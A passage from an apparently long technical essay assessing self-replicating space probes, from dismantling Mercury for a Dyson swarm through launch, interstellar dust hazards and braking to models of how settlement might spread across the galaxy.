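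Acorns show that a very small object can start a large construction project. However, an acorn has soil, water, microbes and air around it, and an oak doesn't have to make computer chips or rockets. Armstrong and Sandberg also cite a design for a molecular assembler lighter than any bacterium, but admit that there is no known way to build it. Their 30-gram figure is best read as a guess about what very advanced technology might achieve.

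### Taking Mercury apart

Once machines can copy themselves, they can collect energy on an enormous scale. Armstrong and Sandberg illustrate this with a Dyson swarm, a collection of separate mirrors around the Sun that focus sunlight onto heat engines or solar cells. The swarm would power their probe launches. It would be built from Mercury, which is rich in iron and close to the Sun. Half of the planet's 3.3 × 10²³ kilograms would be enough to cover a whole sphere around the Sun, at Mercury's distance, with mirrors of 3.9 kilograms per square metre. That is equivalent to a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick.

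The work begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. Sunlight there carries about 9,000 watts per square metre. Armstrong and Sandberg assume a third of it becomes usable power, so the panels supply 3 gigawatts. A tenth of that, 300 megawatts, goes into lifting material off the planet. Each kilogram needs about 9 megajoules to escape Mercury's gravity, so the launchers can lift 33 kilograms a second, or about a million tonnes a year. Half the material is suitable for collectors and makes about 135 square kilometres of them. Processing it and placing the collectors in orbit takes five years. The new collectors then beam their power back to Mercury, so the launchers can lift far more.

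They calculate that this loop would use up Mercury in 31 years and 85 days, removing most of the mass in the last four years.

The result depends only weakly on most of the inputs. The swarm has to grow from one square kilometre to about 4 × 10¹⁶ square kilometres, which takes 55 doublings. Starting with a thousandth of the panels adds only ten more. The table below uses a simplified calculation, in which lifting a kilogram always takes 9 megajoules. This calculation gives 36 years instead of 31.

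| Change to the inputs | Years to use up Mercury |
|---|---|
| None | 36 |
| Start with 1,000 square metres of panels instead of a square kilometre | 43 |
| Spend 1% of the energy on lifting instead of 10% | 59 |
| Take 10 years to process material instead of 5 | 63 |
| Take 50 years to process material instead of 5 | 240 |

The processing delay matters most, but even a tenfold increase leaves a total of a few centuries.

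The plan requires full automation. In its last four years, machines would have to remove material at roughly 800 million times the rate at which humanity now extracts it from the Earth. If each machine needed human workers, the supply of workers would limit the number of machines and the exponential growth would stop. Growth would also stop if the machines depended on "vitamin parts", which they cannot make themselves. If 4% of the collectors' mass had to come from Earth, the shipments would weigh almost a tenth as much as the Moon.

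The calculation also assumes that only energy limits growth. Diggers, refineries and launchers would have to multiply as fast as the collectors, doubling about every eight and a half months. If they took a year to double, 55 doublings would take 55 years. If they doubled about every 52 years, like Freitas's seed, it would take 2,900 years.

### Heat, scarce parts and breakdowns

Waste heat sets a limit that faster copying cannot overcome. Armstrong and Sandberg mention that Mercury's core might be hard to cool, but their model doesn't limit heat. In the model, nine tenths of the energy goes into processing or is lost. If all of that became heat on the planet during the last four years, the surface would have to reach about 13,000 °C to radiate it away, more than twice as hot as the surface of the Sun. The machines would melt at a far lower temperature.

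Keeping Mercury's surface at about 730 °C would extend the time needed to dismantle the planet to some 120,000 years. If the ore were refined in orbit and the launchers released only a tenth as much heat as the energy they put into lifting, the job would take about 1,300 years. Lighter collectors would help even more, because an iron film a thousandth of a millimetre thick could cover the whole sphere with 0.1% of Mercury's mass, not counting the struts. Dismantling the whole planet in 31 years is therefore not believable, but a swarm of collectors could still be finished very quickly by galactic standards.

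The finished swarm would also have to shed heat as infrared light, which astronomers look for around other stars. A flat, dark panel at Mercury's distance would settle at about 260 °C. That is too hot for ordinary chips, so the computers would need shade and large radiators, or an orbit further out.

Rare materials matter less for mirrors, which need mostly iron, than for the factories that make them. In Freitas's design, about two thirds of the ore is needed just to supply molybdenum, which makes up less than two parts per million of the rock. Designers could often substitute a more common metal. Chips are harder to replace. Freitas started from the output per worker of chip factories in his day and assumed that a one-tonne robot would replace each worker. On those figures, the machines to make the factory's electronics would have outweighed the whole seed. He proposed that half of them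 spend 267 years building more of their own kind before starting on electronics. This addresses the quantity of chips, but it does not show how the robots would make the extremely precise equipment a chip factory needs.

Growth also stops if machines wear out as fast as they multiply. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) models the growth rate as the rate at which each robot adds new robots minus the rate at which robots retire. If each robot makes one copy a year, wear hardly slows growth when robots last ten years on average, but stops it when they last only one. Freitas allows for wear by including 154,000 tonnes of workshops and spares and 7,700 repair robots. He suggests that careful error correction might keep a factory going for 5,000 years.

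Breakdowns would make collisions more likely. Collectors at Mercury's distance orbit at about 48 kilometres per second, so two whose paths cross at ten degrees would collide at about 8 kilometres per second, and the fragments could hit others. Armstrong and Sandberg reply that suitable orbits exist and that the collectors would have ample energy for steering. That is a fair answer for working collectors, but broken ones cannot steer. A swarm covering 1% of the sphere would be much easier to manage and would still intercept about 200 billion times the power humanity uses.

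### How close anyone has come

Nobody has built a machine that copies itself from raw material. According to *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (2020), the only self-replicating hardware so far consists of self-assembling systems, which join ready-made pieces. The RepRap 3D printer, which first produced a copy in 2008, prints many of its own plastic parts, but people supply its motors and electronics and assemble it.

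Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Canada, is trying to close the gap with lunar material. His *Are self replicating machines feasible* examines whether a machine on the Moon could obtain all its materials there, and leaves practical problems such as dust for later. *Self replicating probes in SETI* proposes printing neural-network circuits from similar materials, which might avoid the need for a conventional chip factory, and calls self-replication "imminent". *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) adds that a probe could build nuclear reactors on the Moon. These proposals make it look more achievable for a machine to obtain all its materials, but "imminent" is too strong because nobody has yet combined the pieces into a working factory that copies itself.

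Other engineers plan to start without closure. *Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization* (2016) recommends starting with a simple lunar industry that cannot copy itself, then adding abilities. It leaves lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips, until robots have had a couple more decades of development. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026) expects robots to put up towers, tanks and imported reactors well before they can make the working components, and warns that surplus steel cannot replace missing electronics.

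Recent estimates of how fast robots could multiply start from the whole economy instead of a small seed. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a self-described rough research note, Davidson and Hadshar argue that robot factories could double about once a year with today's physical technology if AI did all the mental work. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* reaches a similar figure from US government tables of what each industry buys from the others. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that the number of robots might double in months, noting that fruit flies, which have brains and limbs, can double their biomass in less than a week.

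These estimates are weak evidence about whether a probe could copy itself. Earth's industry already makes every kind of machine it uses, but it relies on billions of people and on suppliers all over the planet. Replacing the people with robots would not show that the same industry could fit into 500 tonnes, let alone 30 grams. NASA's team said that nobody knew the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy, and the recent estimates do not give that figure.

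Robot production is still small. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* puts output at about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, doubling every six months. At that pace, it would take two and a half years to reach 500,000 a year, the most that the present supply of high-precision reducers allows. A reducer is a set of gears that turns a motor's fast spin into slow, exact movement. Epoch AI expects this limit to rise. But human-run factories make these robots, so their growth is weak evidence about self-copying. *When will androids outnumber humans?* treats robots building robots as hypothetical because its production data do not constrain that process.

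Computing in orbit tests a different part of the plan, running chips on sunlight in space. In May 2025 the Chinese company ADA Space launched 12 satellites designed to process data in orbit. In November 2025 the American start-up Starcloud launched a satellite carrying an Nvidia H100, a chip used in AI data centres, and later trained a small language model on it. Also in November, Google announced that it would launch two test satellites with its own AI chips by early 2027. A radiator panel at 27 °C sheds at most about 920 watts per square metre from its two sides combined, so a one-gigawatt data centre in orbit would need more than a square kilometre of radiator. The satellites in orbit have no closure, because factories on Earth made all their parts.

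## Crossing the space between stars

To settle another star, a self-copying factory must still work after a launch, a long cruise, braking and a landing. Launch and braking change its speed by the same amount, but only the launch can use equipment at home, which determines most of the design.

### Launch

A rocket has to carry its fuel, so at first it burns fuel mainly to move other fuel. The relativistic rocket equation gives the cost:

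Δv = *c* tanh[(*u*/*c*) ln(*m*₀/*m*₁)]

Here Δv is the change in speed, *c* is the speed of light, *u* is the speed of the exhaust, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the masses before and after the burn. Well below light speed, each additional change in speed equal to *u* multiplies the required starting mass by about 2.7.

The exhaust speed *u* depends on η, the share of the fuel's mass that turns into energy, through *u*/*c* = √(2η − η²), where *c* is the speed of light. After setting aside 5% of the rocket for engines and structure, Armstrong and Sandberg put η at 0.079% for fission, 0.36% for fusion and 17.6% for antimatter, which gives exhaust speeds of 4.0%, 8.4% and 56.7% of light speed. The table gives the launch mass of a probe that has to bring a 30-gram replicator to a stop. The last three rows are Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, and the first applies the same equation to a slower flight.

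| Cruising speed, as a share of light speed | Antimatter | Fusion | Fission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 36 grams | 99 grams | 380 grams |
| 50% | 79 grams | 20 kg | 31 tonnes |
| 80% | 208 grams | 13.6 tonnes | 32 million tonnes |
| 99% | 3.2 kg | 1.3 billion tonnes | about 490 times the mass of the Earth |

These masses assume that the probe uses its rocket only to brake. A probe that also launched by rocket would have to change its speed twice, which squares the ratio of starting mass to final mass. The fission probe for 50% of light speed would grow from 31 tonnes to 32 million tonnes. Armstrong and Sandberg therefore supply the launch energy from a fixed launcher at home, which can be reused.

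One candidate is a coilgun, which pulls a projectile along a line of electromagnets. At 10,000 times Earth's gravity, a probe would take five minutes to reach 10% of light speed. The barrel would have to be 4.6 million kilometres long, twelve times the distance to the Moon. Electronics in guided artillery shells survive comparable acceleration, but only for thousandths of a second.

A laser can launch a craft without a barrel by pushing on a thin mirror, or lightsail, attached to it. Light pushes so weakly that a perfect mirror needs 150 megawatts for every newton of thrust. By the time the craft reaches 10% of light speed, even a perfect sail has turned only about a tenth of the beam's energy into motion, because the reflected light carries most of the energy away. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that their launcher is at least 50% efficient, which is plausible for a coilgun but too high for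 a laser at this speed.

Lightsails have received more recent work than coilguns. *Propellantless space exploration* (2025), a review, traces the laser-driven sail to the physicist Robert Forward in 1962 and says the technology is at the stage of concepts and early experiments. The best-known plan is Breakthrough Starshot, a private project announced in 2016. In the design Kelvin Long describes in *Calculations of Particle Bombardment due to Dust and Charged Particles* (2023), a 100-gigawatt laser on the ground would push a sail about three metres across, carrying a craft of about a gram, to 20% of light speed within minutes. The trip to Proxima Centauri would take 21 years at that speed, according to *Photonic Lightsails* (2025). The craft would not be able to stop at its target. By 2025 the project had largely stopped work, having spent only a small part of the $100 million its backer had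 promised.

The sail must be extremely light and reflective without melting. *Project Setu* (2026), a design study, rules out ordinary coatings of aluminium, silver or gold because they would absorb too much heat and vaporise under a beam of several gigawatts. A promising alternative is a photonic crystal, a very thin membrane with a regular pattern of holes that makes it lighter and more reflective. In *High-Power Laser Drives Motion in Ultra-thin Photonic Crystal Lightsails* (2026), experimenters hung such a membrane from soft supports, like a trampoline, to measure how far the laser's pressure moved it. The experiment provides useful evidence of how real sail material responds to a strong beam, but the membrane was tethered in a laboratory, and nobody has sent a laser-driven craft anywhere.

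### Dust and gas on the way

A cruising probe runs into thin gas and dust. Long calculates the effect on a Starshot craft at 20% of light speed. If all the nearby dust came in typical grains of 3 × 10⁻¹³ grams, each square centimetre of the craft's front would take about 35,000 hits of half a joule each on the way to Proxima Centauri. If it all came in grains of a billionth of a gram, each square centimetre would take about ten hits of 1,800 joules, each as energetic as a rifle bullet. The total is about 18 kilojoules per square centimetre in both cases.

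Small dust grains wear away the front of the craft. Hoang, Lazarian and colleagues (2016), in *The interaction of relativistic spacecrafts with the interstellar medium*, modelled each grain as a cluster of atoms that heats a small spot until it explodes into vapour and leaves a crater. They calculated that dust would strip about half a millimetre from a craft travelling at 20% of light speed through a column of gas containing 3 × 10¹⁷ hydrogen atoms per square centimetre. The column between the Sun and Alpha Centauri, the star system that includes Proxima, contains one to three times that amount. They recommend a graphite shield 1 to 3 millimetres thick, which is close to Long's estimate of 1.4 to 3 millimetres. These are calculations, and *Radiation conditions in relativistic interstellar flight* (2020) notes that there is no established theory of how grains strike solid targets at such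 speeds.

A galactic journey is much longer, but each grain does less damage to a slower probe. In the model, the depth of wear is proportional to the distance and to the square of the speed. Gas in the galaxy's disc averages about one atom per cubic centimetre, several times the density near the Sun. A probe crossing 1,000 light years of it at 10% of light speed would lose roughly half a metre of graphite. At half the speed of light, it would need more than 12 metres. The graphite lost at the lower speed would weigh little more than 100 grams if the shield's front measured one square centimetre. The probe could also drop the rest of the shield before braking, so it would not need extra fuel to slow it down.

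A narrow probe also has to keep pointing forwards. A 380-gram probe with a front of one square centimetre would be a rod at least 20 centimetres long, and turning sideways would expose at least twenty times as much area. *Electromagnetic forces on a relativistic spacecraft in the interstellar medium* (2017) finds that dust impacts set a craft spinning, and that collisions give it an electric charge, which allows the galaxy's magnetic field to turn it around. The probe would need a steering system that kept working throughout the cruise.

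### One large grain

A single big grain can destroy a probe at once. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that their probe can survive an impact of 800 kilojoules, about the energy of a grenade, and repair itself afterwards. The smallest deadly grain then has a mass of

*m* = *E* / [*c*²(γ − 1)], where γ = 1/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²)

and *E* is 800 kilojoules. At 99% of light speed, the grain weighs 1.5 billionths of a gram and is about ten micrometres across. At 10% of light speed, it weighs 1.8 millionths of a gram and is about a tenth of a millimetre across, like fine sand.

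A probe with frontal area *A* that travels a distance *d* meets on average *dAρ* deadly grains, where *ρ* is their number per unit of volume. Its chance of meeting none is exp(−*dAρ*). The number of launches needed for one arrival on average is therefore

*R* = exp(*dAρ*)

The figure of about 31 launches mentioned earlier is Armstrong and Sandberg's result for the most distant galaxies a probe could reach. Their text gives the distance as 4.09 megaparsecs, but their table shows that it should be 4.09 gigaparsecs, or about 13 billion light years. At the smaller distance, one launch would almost always be enough. They round the result up to 40 launches "in order to guarantee that one arrives", but if each probe has a one in 31 chance of arriving, all 40 will fail about a quarter of the time. About 140 launches would make at least one arrival 99% certain.

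They admit that dust inside galaxies is far denser, perhaps too dense to launch intergalactic probes directly from the Sun. They give no estimate for flights between stars, but measurements from two spacecraft, Ulysses and Galileo, make one possible. Both crossed a stream of interstellar dust passing through the solar system. In *Aspects of the Mass Distribution of Interstellar Dust Grains*, Landgraf, Baggaley and colleagues analysed the hits on their dust detectors. They found that one grain heavier than 10⁻¹⁴ kilograms crosses each square metre every million seconds, or about twelve days. The stream moves at 26 kilometres per second, so there is about one such grain in every 26 cubic kilometres.

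Deadly grains are much heavier and rarer than that. According to *Collisional Consequences of Big Interstellar Grains*, the number of grains above a given mass is proportional to that mass raised to the power −1.1. Extending this rule to deadly grains gives the following results for a frontal area of one square centimetre.

| Cruising speed, as a share of light speed | Deadly grains met per 1,000 light years | Launches per arrival over 1,000 light years | Launches per arrival over 10,000 light years |
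|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.06 | 1.06 | 1.8 |
| 20% | 0.3 | 1.3 | 18 |
| 50% | 2.7 | 14 | 400 billion |
| 99% | 150 | 10⁶⁶ | hopeless |

Speed matters far more than anything else in the table. At 10% of light speed, two probes per star would be ample over 1,000 light years, since both would be lost only about once in 300 attempts. At 99% of light speed, an unshielded probe would hit a grain capable of destroying it about every seven light years.

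At the same dust density, Starshot seems to face a larger risk than its researchers calculated. Hoang and colleagues estimate that a grain 15 micrometres in radius would vaporise a one-gram craft travelling at 20% of light speed. From measured dust flows, they put the chance of hitting a grain larger than 10 micrometres on the way to Alpha Centauri at about 8 in 100 million. This estimate seems to leave out the craft's own speed, which is 2,300 times that of the dust stream. Multiplying by that factor raises the chance to about 1 in 5,400. The dust density used in the table above gives a higher chance, roughly 1 in 200 for a craft three millimetres wide. A project that sends many craft could tolerate either risk.

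The galactic estimate extends well beyond the grains that spacecraft have measured, which weigh up to about 10⁻¹² kilograms. Radar has detected heavier particles that may come from other stars. Landgraf and colleagues conclude that these do not belong to the same stream as the smaller grains, so a separate population of large grains might exist. *An Optical Survey for mm-Sized Interstellar Meteoroids* (Musci, Weryk and colleagues, 2011) used cameras to measure the paths of 1,739 meteors over Canada and found none that was clearly interstellar. Its upper limit for particles above 2 × 10⁻⁷ kilograms still allows the number of grains to fall more slowly with mass, with a power of about 1.0 instead of 1.1. A probe at 10% of light speed would then meet 0.2 deadly grains per 1,000 light years instead of 0.06.

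Other evidence suggests that the danger is lower. Krüger, Strub and colleagues (2015), in *16 Years of Ulysses Interstellar Dust Measurements in the Solar System*, confirmed that there are large grains near the Sun but found only a third of the total dust density that earlier analyses had. The Sun's neighbourhood may also be atypical. *Brilliant Pebbles* (2008) reports an argument by the astronomer Bruce Draine that the galaxy as a whole cannot contain such a high proportion of large grains. However, most of the disc has more dust in total than the Sun's neighbourhood does.

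The 800-kilojoule threshold is also generous. It equals the energy of about 190 grams of TNT, half the probe's own weight of 380 grams. If a tenth of that energy were fatal and dust were ten times as common, the slow probe would meet about eight deadly grains per 1,000 light years, and one arrival would take more than 2,000 launches. Over 100 light years, one arrival would still take only about two launches. Stars near the Sun are a few light years apart, so a slow-moving civilisation could still leave its home star, though it might have to travel in short hops.

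### Radiation and old age

Gas atoms act as radiation when a probe hits them fast enough. At 10% of light speed, a hydrogen atom strikes with about 4.7 million electronvolts of energy and stops within a fraction of a millimetre, so the dust shield easily absorbs it. At 30% of light speed and above, however, more than a billion particles a second hit each square centimetre, and an unshielded astronaut would receive radiation comparable to that in a reactor core, according to *Pros and Cons of relativistic interstellar flight* (2018). *Radiation Hazard of Relativistic Interstellar Flight* finds that a crewed ship at 80–90% of light speed would need a front shield of several metres of titanium or tens of metres of water.

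Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from distant sources, arrive from every side and pass through any shield a light probe could carry. In the solar system, about four cross each square centimetre every second when the Sun is quiet, and more do in interstellar space. A flight of 1,000 light years at 10% of light speed takes 10,000 years. In that time, about one particle would cross every 80 square nanometres, a patch only a few times wider than a DNA molecule. Most would do no harm, but some would break a chemical bond or damage a transistor. If the replicator stores its plans as densely as DNA does, it will need many copies and strong error correction. A million-year flight across the galaxy would cause a hundred times as much damage.

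Armstrong and Sandberg expect a probe's contents to be inert for most of the flight. The front of a slow probe would then settle at about −190 °C in gas as thin as that near the Sun, and the cold would slow chemical decay. But an inert machine can't repair itself, and they assume in their dust calculation that the probe can. It would have to switch on from time to time, which takes power. Hoang and colleagues suggest generating electricity from the heat of gas striking the front. For the slow probe, that heat comes to about three milliwatts per square centimetre in gas of average density. A generator would convert only a fraction of it, which might be enough to check and recopy some data but not to run a repair workshop. Nobody has tested a computer or a factory for even a hundredth of the time such a flight would take.

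Fuel can also decay during the journey. The fission probe uses uranium-235, which has a half-life of 704 million years, so hardly any would decay on a journey within the galaxy, but most would be gone after the billions of years needed to reach the farthest galaxies. Decay is a bigger problem for the fusion design, which burns deuterium and tritium. Tritium has a half-life of only 12.3 years, so less than half a per cent would remain after a century. Burning deuterium and helium-3 instead would solve this, because both are stable and they release about as much energy for their mass, but they are harder to ignite and would need a better engine.

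### Braking and landing

The launcher stays behind, so a probe that brakes by rocket must carry its own fuel. The masses in the first table are based on engines far better than any that exist. The nuclear rockets the United States tested in the 1960s expelled hydrogen at about 8 kilometres per second. Armstrong and Sandberg's fission engine would have to expel its exhaust at about 12,000 kilometres per second. They assume that it extracts 90% of the fuel's energy. If it extracted only 50%, the mass of a probe travelling at half the speed of light would rise from 31 tonnes to about 3,500. At 10% of light speed, the same change would raise the mass from 380 grams to only 890.

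The 380-gram probe has another problem that the rocket equation doesn't cover. A chain reaction stops if too many neutrons escape from the fuel, so it needs a minimum amount of fuel. For a bare ball of uranium-235 this is about 50 kilograms, and even the best arrangement of uranium dissolved in water takes about 800 grams, plus several litres of water. A 380-gram uranium rocket would not work as an ordinary reactor. Designers would need a different fuel, an outside source of neutrons, or a much heavier probe. A 500-kilogram replicator would need a probe of about 6 tonnes, which would have enough fuel to sustain a chain reaction until the very end of the burn.

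A magnetic sail could replace most of the fuel needed for braking. It is a loop of superconducting wire whose magnetic field deflects charged particles in interstellar gas, which slows the craft. If the field covers a constant area, the craft loses about 63% of its remaining speed each time it sweeps through its own mass of gas. To slow from 10% of light speed to 0.1%, it has to sweep through 4.6 times its own mass. Interstellar gas near the Sun is so thin that a one-kilogram craft would have to sweep a path about 1.6 kilometres wide to slow that much over a light year. The path would have to be wider where many of the atoms carry no charge, because a magnetic field doesn't deflect those.

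After a magnetic sail had slowed a probe to 300 kilometres per second, a small rocket could stop it with fuel weighing less than 3% of the craft. The sail would save the most fuel on fast probes, which otherwise need enormous amounts. Armstrong and Sandberg mention magnetic sails, which no spacecraft has flown, but leave them out of their calculations to stay conservative.

Aiming looks less difficult. During a 10,000-year flight, a typical star moves more than half a light year relative to the Sun, so the probe has to aim at the star's future position. The Gaia space telescope has measured the sideways motion of many stars so precisely that the error over 1,000 light years would be about 60 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. A probe could correct that error halfway through the flight by changing its velocity by about 60 metres per second. It would also have to manage its electric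 charge. Hoang and colleagues calculate that the galaxy's magnetic field would bend the path of a fully charged small craft into a curve with a radius of about 500 light years. The bend would be negligible on the way to Alpha Centauri but not on a flight of 1,000 light years.

The probe then has to find an asteroid with suitable materials and match its orbit. The landing itself takes little fuel because an asteroid's gravity is so weak. But a 30-gram replicator has very little room for telescopes and spare engines. It would also have to choose its landing site alone, because from 1,000 light years away it would wait 2,000 years for a reply from home.

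### The energy bill

Armstrong and Sandberg's "six hours" is the time their Dyson swarm would take to collect the energy to launch their fusion probes. They count 762 million galaxies within reach at 80% of light speed and send two probes to each, or about 1.5 billion. Each probe weighs 15 tonnes and needs 9 × 10²⁰ joules of kinetic energy. The total is 1.4 × 10³⁰ joules, and a launcher that wastes half its energy needs twice that. The swarm turns a third of the Sun's light into usable power, about 1.3 × 10²⁶ watts. Dividing the launcher's energy by this power gives 21,600 seconds, or six hours.

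The arithmetic is right for these inputs. (The paper's table has a slip in another column: the kinetic energy of the one-kilogram probe without a rocket should be 5.47 × 10¹⁷ joules, not 5.47 × 10¹⁸. The total below it uses the right value.) The probe's shape is harder to accept. Sending only two per galaxy depends on each having a front of about one square centimetre, and a 15-tonne probe that narrow would be 150 kilometres long at the density of water. A compact craft with a front of one square metre would meet 10,000 times as many grains. It could carry a heavy shield, but the calculation doesn't include one. The six-hour figure is therefore a fair estimate of the energy needed to launch that much mass at that speed, but it doesn't show that the probes would arrive.

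Settling only this galaxy takes far less energy, because the probes can fly more slowly. A 380-gram fission probe at 10% of light speed carries 1.7 × 10¹⁴ joules, about as much as 40,000 tonnes of TNT. Two probes for each of the galaxy's 250 billion stars would carry 8.5 × 10²⁵ joules. A coilgun that wastes half its power would use about 1.3 seconds of the swarm's output to launch them all, and lasers would use about seven seconds' worth at best. Even if dust made it necessary to send 464 probes to every star, the earlier estimate for a flight of 100,000 light years, the coilgun would use only about five minutes' worth. These times measure only energy, and a real programme would spread the launches over years or centuries.

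With 500-tonne replicators, the energy for two probes per star rises to about 260 days of the swarm's output. The swarm could still supply that, but there would not be enough fuel. Each probe would weigh about 6,300 tonnes, and the whole fleet would need 2.7 × 10¹⁸ kilograms of uranium-235. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that Mercury contains about 3 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of uranium, less than 1% of which is uranium-235. At the same concentration, all the rocky planets together would not hold enough.

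Fusion would solve this problem if someone could build the engine. Jupiter has far more deuterium and helium-3 than the fleet would need. Each probe would weigh about 1,600 tonnes, so launching the fleet would take about 68 days of the swarm's output. The home system could also launch far fewer probes, using fission, and the factories they build could launch the rest.

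## How settlement would spread through the galaxy

Once a probe can reach a neighbouring star and build more probes there, settlement can advance across the galaxy as a moving front. The front's speed is the length of one hop divided by the time taken to fly it and then build the next probes:

front speed = *d* / (*d*/*v* + *T*)

Here *d* is the length of the hop, *v* is the probe's speed and *T* is the time from landing to the next launch. *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* (Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues, 2019) uses this formula for regions where suitable stars are plentiful, then adjusts it for targets closer than a probe's full range.

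Suppose that probes make hops of 10 light years at 10% of light speed, and that each new factory needs 500 years to build a copy. The flight takes 100 years, so a full cycle takes 600, and the front moves at 1.7% of light speed. The Sun is about 27,000 light years from the galaxy's centre, which puts the far edge of the disc nearly 80,000 light years away. The front would get there in about 5 million years. (Freitas's design needs 1,000 years for its first copy, which would raise the total to about 9 million.)

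| Length of hop | Probe speed, as a share of light speed | Years to build a copy | Front speed, as a share of light speed | Time to cover 80,000 light years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 light years | 10% | 500 | 1.7% | 4.8 million years |
| 10 light years | 50% | 500 | 1.9% | 4.2 million years |
| 10 light years | 10% | 50 | 6.7% | 1.2 million years |
| 10 light years | 10% | 10,000 | 0.1% | 81 million years |
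| 1,000 light years | 10% | 500 | 9.5% | 840,000 years |
| No stops | 10% | None | 10% | 800,000 years |
| 10 light years | 0.0057% (Voyager 1) | 500 | 0.0057% | 1.4 billion years |

When hops are short and probes are fast, building takes most of the time. Making the probes five times as fast then saves little, while making the factories ten times as fast cuts the total by three quarters. At Voyager 1's speed, the flights take nearly all the time. Karnofsky's figure of 1.4 billion years leaves out the stops, but 8,000 stops of 500 years each would add only 4 million years.

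The quickest plan in the table launches a probe from home to every star. Armstrong and Sandberg favour this kind of high fan-out, in which one settled system launches directly to a very large number of destinations. But the longest flights would last 800,000 years with no repair base on the way, and by the earlier dust estimates they would need hundreds of probes per star. Travelling in hops of 1,000 light years avoids most of that risk and takes only 5% longer.

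A real settlement front would move more slowly than the formula implies, because the next free star is rarely straight ahead. In a 1978 simulation by the physicist Eric Jones, which Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues summarise, the front moved at 6% of the ships' speed, partly because each colony had to build up a large population before it sent out settlers. At that ratio, ships flying at 10% of light speed would take 13 million years to reach the far edge of the galaxy.

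The time needed to settle the galaxy depends much less on the number of stars than on the distance. Going from one settled system to 100 billion takes 36 doublings, which at 600 years each would take about 22,000 years if there were always free stars nearby. Armstrong and Sandberg cite a range of 50 million to one billion years for settling the disc with slow ships. Spread across 8,000 hops, that allows between 6,000 and 125,000 years per hop, so even settlers who took 125,000 years per hop could finish in a tenth of the galaxy's age.

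### Slow fronts and empty regions

*Galactic Civilizations* (Newman and Sagan, 1978) models settlement as diffusion, the process by which a drop of ink spreads through water. People leave crowded systems faster than sparsely populated ones, and no system can hold more people than its resources support. In one version of the model the population does not grow, so it thins out as it spreads, while in the other it grows until each system is full.

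The result depends mainly on the growth rate. A colony that starts with 10,000 people and launches ships only when it has a billion would wait about 580 years at 2% growth a year. At 0.01% it would wait 115,000 years, and 8,000 such waits add up to 920 million years. At 0.001% the total is 9.2 billion years, close to the age of the galaxy. This calculation is simpler than Newman and Sagan's, but it shows how they could assume very low growth and get times to fill the galaxy that approach or exceed its age.

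The model in which crowding drives settlement fits machines poorly. Building probes requires enough industry, which may have nothing to do with how many people live nearby. Crowding is a doubtful motive even for living settlers, since a world of 10 billion people growing at 1% a year would have to send away 100 million people annually just to stay the same size.

Landis (1998), in *The Fermi Paradox*, gave a different reason why settlement might stop. He assumed that ships have a maximum range and that colonies soon develop their own cultures, because messages take years to arrive. In his model, each colony has a probability *P* of developing a culture that founds further colonies, and otherwise it founds none. This makes the spread of settlement a percolation problem, like water seeping through porous rock. Below a critical value of *P*, settlement always stops eventually. Well above it,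 settlement continues but leaves small gaps behind colonies that founded no others. Near the critical value, huge settled regions exist beside huge empty ones.

The critical value falls steeply as the ships' range increases. According to percolation theory, if stars are scattered at random, settlement continues only if each colonising culture has, on average, about 2.7 others within range. Near the Sun there is about one star system per 430 cubic light years, so a ship with a range of 10 light years can reach about ten systems, and settlement continues if more than 28% of colonies become colonisers. With a range of 100 light years, the threshold is about 0.03%. Landis's empty regions would therefore exist only if ships had a short range and many colonies never became colonisers.

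For machines, *P* is the share of factories that work and go on launching. Designers could make it high, since a factory with a fixed program need not develop a culture. But a fault shared by every copy could stop all of them. Landis's model does not cover that case because it treats colonies as independent.

Stars also move, which most earlier models ignored. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues simulated up to 10,000 suitable systems drifting at about 30 kilometres per second. Each settled system sends a probe to the unsettled system it can reach soonest. If none is within range, the launch is delayed until one drifts close enough. The other inputs are the probes' speed, the interval between launches and the share of systems that settlers could use. The researchers call the scarcity of usable worlds the Aurora effect, after a Kim Stanley Robinson novel in which settlers cannot live on a planet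 that looked habitable.

In this model the settlement front never stops for good, because the fastest stars carry settlements forward at about 100 kilometres per second even when probes contribute almost nothing. At that speed a settlement would cross 100,000 light years in 300 million years. The authors give this as an upper limit, but it is a rough one, because a star's random motion mostly takes it around a loop near its usual orbit, not straight across the galaxy. The model also leaves out the galaxy's uneven rotation, which the authors expect to mix settlements faster.

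Crossing the galaxy does not mean keeping it full, because settlements can die or lose the ability to launch. The model gives the share of usable systems that are occupied in the long run as

*X* = 1 − *T*ₗ/*T*ₛ

where *T*ₗ is the average time between launches, including any wait for a target, and *T*ₛ is how long a settlement lasts. If settlements last a million years and launch every 200,000, they occupy 80% of the usable systems. If they die before they can launch, the formula gives zero. However, in one simulation settlements lasted 125,000 years, the average time between launches was 210,000, and some still survived. They were in clusters where usable stars happened to be close together, so neighbours could resettle each other, with large empty regions in between.

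Machines need no habitable planet, which weakens the Aurora effect. A settlement with a range of 10 light years has on average 0.3 targets in reach if only 3% of systems are usable, but about ten if asteroids and starlight are enough. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping 2026) therefore calls the effect "plausibly muted" for machines. The share of systems that stay occupied still depends on how long the machines last. Factories that launched every 500 years and lasted for 5,000, as Freitas hoped, would keep about 90% of systems occupied. If they lasted only 400 years, less than the time between launches, the formula would give zero.

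### Whether anyone would choose to expand

A civilisation might be able to settle the galaxy but choose not to. *On Expansion into the Galaxy*, a 2005 article from Centauri Dreams, describes the physicist Claudius Gros's doubts about the usual comparison between civilisations and living things, which spread into every niche. Birth rates are falling in industrial countries, and people who want to settle space now give intellectual and emotional reasons more often than population pressure. A contented population of stable size might feel no need to expand.

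Digital people who think much faster than humans would have a further reason to stay at home. Light takes 1.3 seconds to travel from the Earth to the Moon, which would feel like 15 days to a digital person running a million times faster than a human. A message to Proxima Centauri would feel to that person as if it took more than 4 million years to arrive. Anyone who valued conversation or shared computing would want to live close to everyone else and would gain very little from distant stars.

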